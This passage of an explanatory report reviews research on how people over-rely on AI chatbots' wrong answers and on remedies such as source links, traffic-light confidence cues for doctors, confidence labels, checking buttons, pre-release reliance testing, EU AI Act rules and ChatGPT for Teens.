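The ratios are low because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers looked more plausible than its right ones. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, while explanations alone increased agreement with both.

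Adding explanations to sources could still help people if the assistant is right often enough. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would answer about 74% of questions correctly with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone would lead to more correct answers only if the assistant was right less than about 57% of the time.

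Participants opened at least one link in about a quarter of the cases where they had the chance, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to open links, so some of this difference may be because more careful people opened them.

An earlier part of the same study tested questioning the chatbot again as a remedy. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT-4o, which made its own errors, and then tried prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right.

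Explanations may be more useful to experts, who can judge the reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, explanations of how an LLM had reached its diagnosis helped doctors diagnose more accurately. Doctors who instead saw a plain answer or a list of possible diagnoses did not do reliably better than doctors without advice.

Sources can mislead experts as well. In the study of skin conditions by Chanda and colleagues, the assistant was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the doctors thought a displayed passage supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. Doctors therefore had good reason to rely more on answers that seemed supported. But when the assistant was wrong, they were also more likely to give up their own correct answers if a passage seemed to support it. A passage on the right subject can seem to support a false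 claim, and a busy doctor may not read closely enough to notice.

### A traffic light for each case

A warning about one particular answer could avoid the main weakness of a general notice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings with 72 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI. In their first trial, doctors with 20 hours of training had still scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors.

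Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of them. Unlike in the first trial, both groups received the flawed advice. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to discourage doctors from expecting perfection.
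- A numerical rating and a traffic light for the particular recommendation, to direct their attention to the doubtful ones.

According to the registered plan listed by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each produce a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, orange if it is at or above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%. All the figures in the table are invented, including the assumed usual accuracy of 85%.

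| Recommendation | Three confidence ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and no model has doubts | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |
| Right, with slight doubts | 95%, 95%, 90% | 93% | Orange |
| Wrong, and one model notices | 95%, 95%, 50% | 80% | Red |
| Wrong, and no model notices | 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | Orange |

One sceptical model can turn the light red, which helps if that model is right but otherwise leads the doctor to rely too little on a sound recommendation. If all three models share an error, the doctor sees the same orange light as for a sound recommendation, or a green light if all three are certain.

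The benefit of using three models depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If each misses one error in five, all three miss an error less than 1% of the time if their misses are independent, and 20% of the time if they always miss the same errors. Some overlap is likely, since current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all failed the film question about Monica's car.

GPT-5.1 is also both the adviser and one of the three checkers. Checking was probably easier for it in the trial than it would be in a clinic, because the researchers had inserted the errors. A model may readily reject someone else's mistake but give a high rating to one it would have made itself.

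Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the answers. According to the registry details published by Syfrah (2026), the best final diagnosis was worth 18 points and a reasonable one 9, while other correct items earned a point or less. Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 percentage points per flawed case. That is roughly half of what doctors seemed to lose with each flawed recommendation in the first trial, though the two trials used different models.

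This is encouraging, but an average over flawed and sound cases can't show whether the cues increased underreliance. If they also made doctors reject good advice, and this lowered the score by 5 points on each sound case, they must have raised it by about 20 points on each flawed case to produce the same average. With these effects, the cues would lower the average score by nearly 4 points in a clinic where one recommendation in 20 was wrong. They would do much better if sound recommendations rarely got a red light.

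The doctors also received both cues together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The accuracy figure would be worth testing alone, because it is much easier to provide than three extra models for every recommendation.

### Confidence labels and checking buttons

Members of the public have less knowledge to use when an indicator raises a doubt. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Four of the six authors worked at Meta, which makes a chatbot, when they did the research.

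Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Half the answers were wrong. In one, the starting dose of a blood-pressure drug was five times too high. Some participants saw a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a statement about whether sources agreed. Others saw only icons for sources, or no indicator.

The indicators had little effect. Participants who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a low-confidence one rated it at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged about 3.77 and 3.62, so indicators that the researchers had assigned regardless of accuracy changed ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. When participants then learned whether the chatbot had been right, their trust rose by 0.45 points if it had and fell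 by 1.42 if it hadn't. As in the experiments with GPT-5, this feedback had a much larger effect than anything else on the screen.

Warren and colleagues measured ratings, not decisions, and each participant saw one answer. Their results provide little evidence about an indicator that people have found accurate over several weeks.

The team had also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what confidence means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or came from its source. One 23-year-old took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

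People can also overtrust an indicator. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and an indicator flags 70 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. A user who checks only the flagged answers makes 160 checks and catches 70 errors, if every check succeeds. If she used to check 300 answers at random, she caught about 30 errors, so she now catches more than twice as many with fewer checks. But if she used to check 800, she caught about 80 errors and now catches about 10 fewer. Indicators can therefore help careless users but harm careful ones who start to treat unflagged answers as verified.

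Liao and Sundar's experiment with the conversational health assistant included a button that checks the answer, which requires a little effort from users. According to McVerry, participants saw a small warning icon, a checking button they had to press before continuing, a checking button they could ignore, or none of these. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so.

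People who chose to press the button may have been suspicious already, so comparing them with the others may exaggerate the button's effect. Because the assistant's information was always false, the experiment also can't show whether the button would have restored confidence in a true answer or just made people suspicious of everything. A real checking tool would sometimes be wrong and mark false claims as true.

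Surveys are a poor guide to how many people would use such a button. Only 39 of the 1,000 American chatbot users in a separate survey by Warren and colleagues said they never verified answers, but most participants in the experiment with Theta never opened a link. Those participants did, however, have less at stake than someone with a real question.

### Spotting overreliance from clicks and keystrokes

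Warnings would annoy people less if they appeared only when someone was accepting answers too readily. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in mouse and keyboard activity. They had 77 people use GPT-4 to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers planted plausible misinformation in the model's answers and checked how much ended up in the participants' work.

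The team used software to group similar sequences of actions and identified five patterns. People who overrelied less began by reading the task carefully and moved around the page in detail, often editing what they had pasted. Those who overrelied more skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept returning to the model's answers. Some hesitated and asked a follow-up question but still accepted the false information.

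These signs are of limited use because people also copy right answers. Someone who pastes a correct train time without editing it behaves just like someone who pastes a wrong one. If the chatbot was usually right, a program that interrupted both would usually do so unnecessarily, and would sometimes cause underreliance. Combining these signs with an estimate of whether the answer is wrong might work better. Liu and colleagues haven't yet tested whether interrupting people at such moments improves their work. To try it, a company would have to log users' actions in detail.

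### Measuring overreliance before release

Before releasing a model, developers could also test how people respond to its errors. In a 2025 position paper, Ibrahim and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, argue that measuring and reducing overreliance should become central to LLM development. Accuracy tests, such as those OpenAI published for ChatGPT in 2025, can't measure overreliance on their own.

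A simple version would show people a sample of the new model's right and wrong answers, and publish the rates of overreliance and underreliance beside its accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that measuring reliance is harder for a chatbot than for a program that recommends option A or B, because a conversation has no single moment when the user accepts the advice, an answer can be partly right, and many questions have no agreed answer. They suggest also recording which sources people open, which follow-up questions they ask and how much of the text they use.

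One proposal for questions without a correct answer is to judge reliance by its outcome. By this standard, someone who relies on an LLM and doesn't achieve what they wanted has overrelied. This makes personal advice easier to study, but it doesn't separate bad judgement from bad luck. A job applicant may follow good advice and lose to a better candidate, while another may follow bad advice and still get the job. Averaging over many people would reduce the problem, provided a comparison group received no advice.

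One objection is that overreliance will matter less as models improve. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that the errors of better models are harder to detect. Both points can be true. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and people follow half of its errors, they get 5% of questions wrong as a result. If a better model is wrong 1% of the time and people follow every error, they get 1% wrong. A developer that reported only the overreliance rate would make the better model look worse (100% against 50%), so it needs to report accuracy as well.

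### Rules, and protections for minors

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The article applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring or credit scoring. Companies must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency, interpret the output correctly and override it. The requirement was originally due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

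Article 14 would not normally cover a general chatbot that somebody asks about chest pain. Its emphasis on awareness also looks weak, since trained doctors and warned students in the trials still followed bad advice. Its requirement that people be able to interpret and override the output may help more, if companies meet it by making errors easier to find.

Blanchard and colleagues also discuss Article 50 of the Act, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Disclosure is useful for other reasons, but GPT-5 was very persuasive even to people who recognised it as a machine. Liability may give companies a better reason to make their AI systems' answers accurate. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

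OpenAI has introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a mode that starts automatically when ChatGPT knows or suspects that a user is under 18. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for Common Sense Media, Torney and Radesky report that the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. But teenagers can make its style friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic, which Torney and Radesky think may conflict with those limits.

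The experiments give more reason to worry about the warm style than about claims to have feelings. Warmth seemed to make adults more likely to agree with wrong answers, but children's belief that a robot had feelings did not predict how often they followed it. None of the changes Torney and Radesky describe concerns how certain the answers sound.

A homework reminder is closer to forced reflection, because the chatbot is supposed to offer step-by-step guidance instead of the answer when a teenager seems to want a shortcut. Torney and Radesky ask how easily a frustrated student could get around this, for example by logging out. They also point out that the guidance can be wrong, as in one of OpenAI's own examples, where a diagram misrepresented the ideal gas law. A student who works through a faulty diagram may become more confident in the mistake.

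Common Sense Media had not tested ChatGPT for Teens when Torney and Radesky wrote. None of the experiments described above tested how children respond to disclaimers, traffic lights, confidence labels, source links, checking buttons or forced reflection. The closest was Warren and colleagues' study, in which three of the eight people interviewed were 16 or 17.

Two studies of children bear on possible remedies, although neither compared children who received a remedy with children who didn't. Most children in the word game stopped following a failing partner when they learned the right answer after every round. The younger students in the chatbot workshops learned about hallucinations but still made their chatbots sound very sure. Immediate correction therefore looks more promising than general lessons about AI's mistakes. But it requires a known right answer, so it could work in a maths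 homework program but not when a child asks why a friend is ignoring her.
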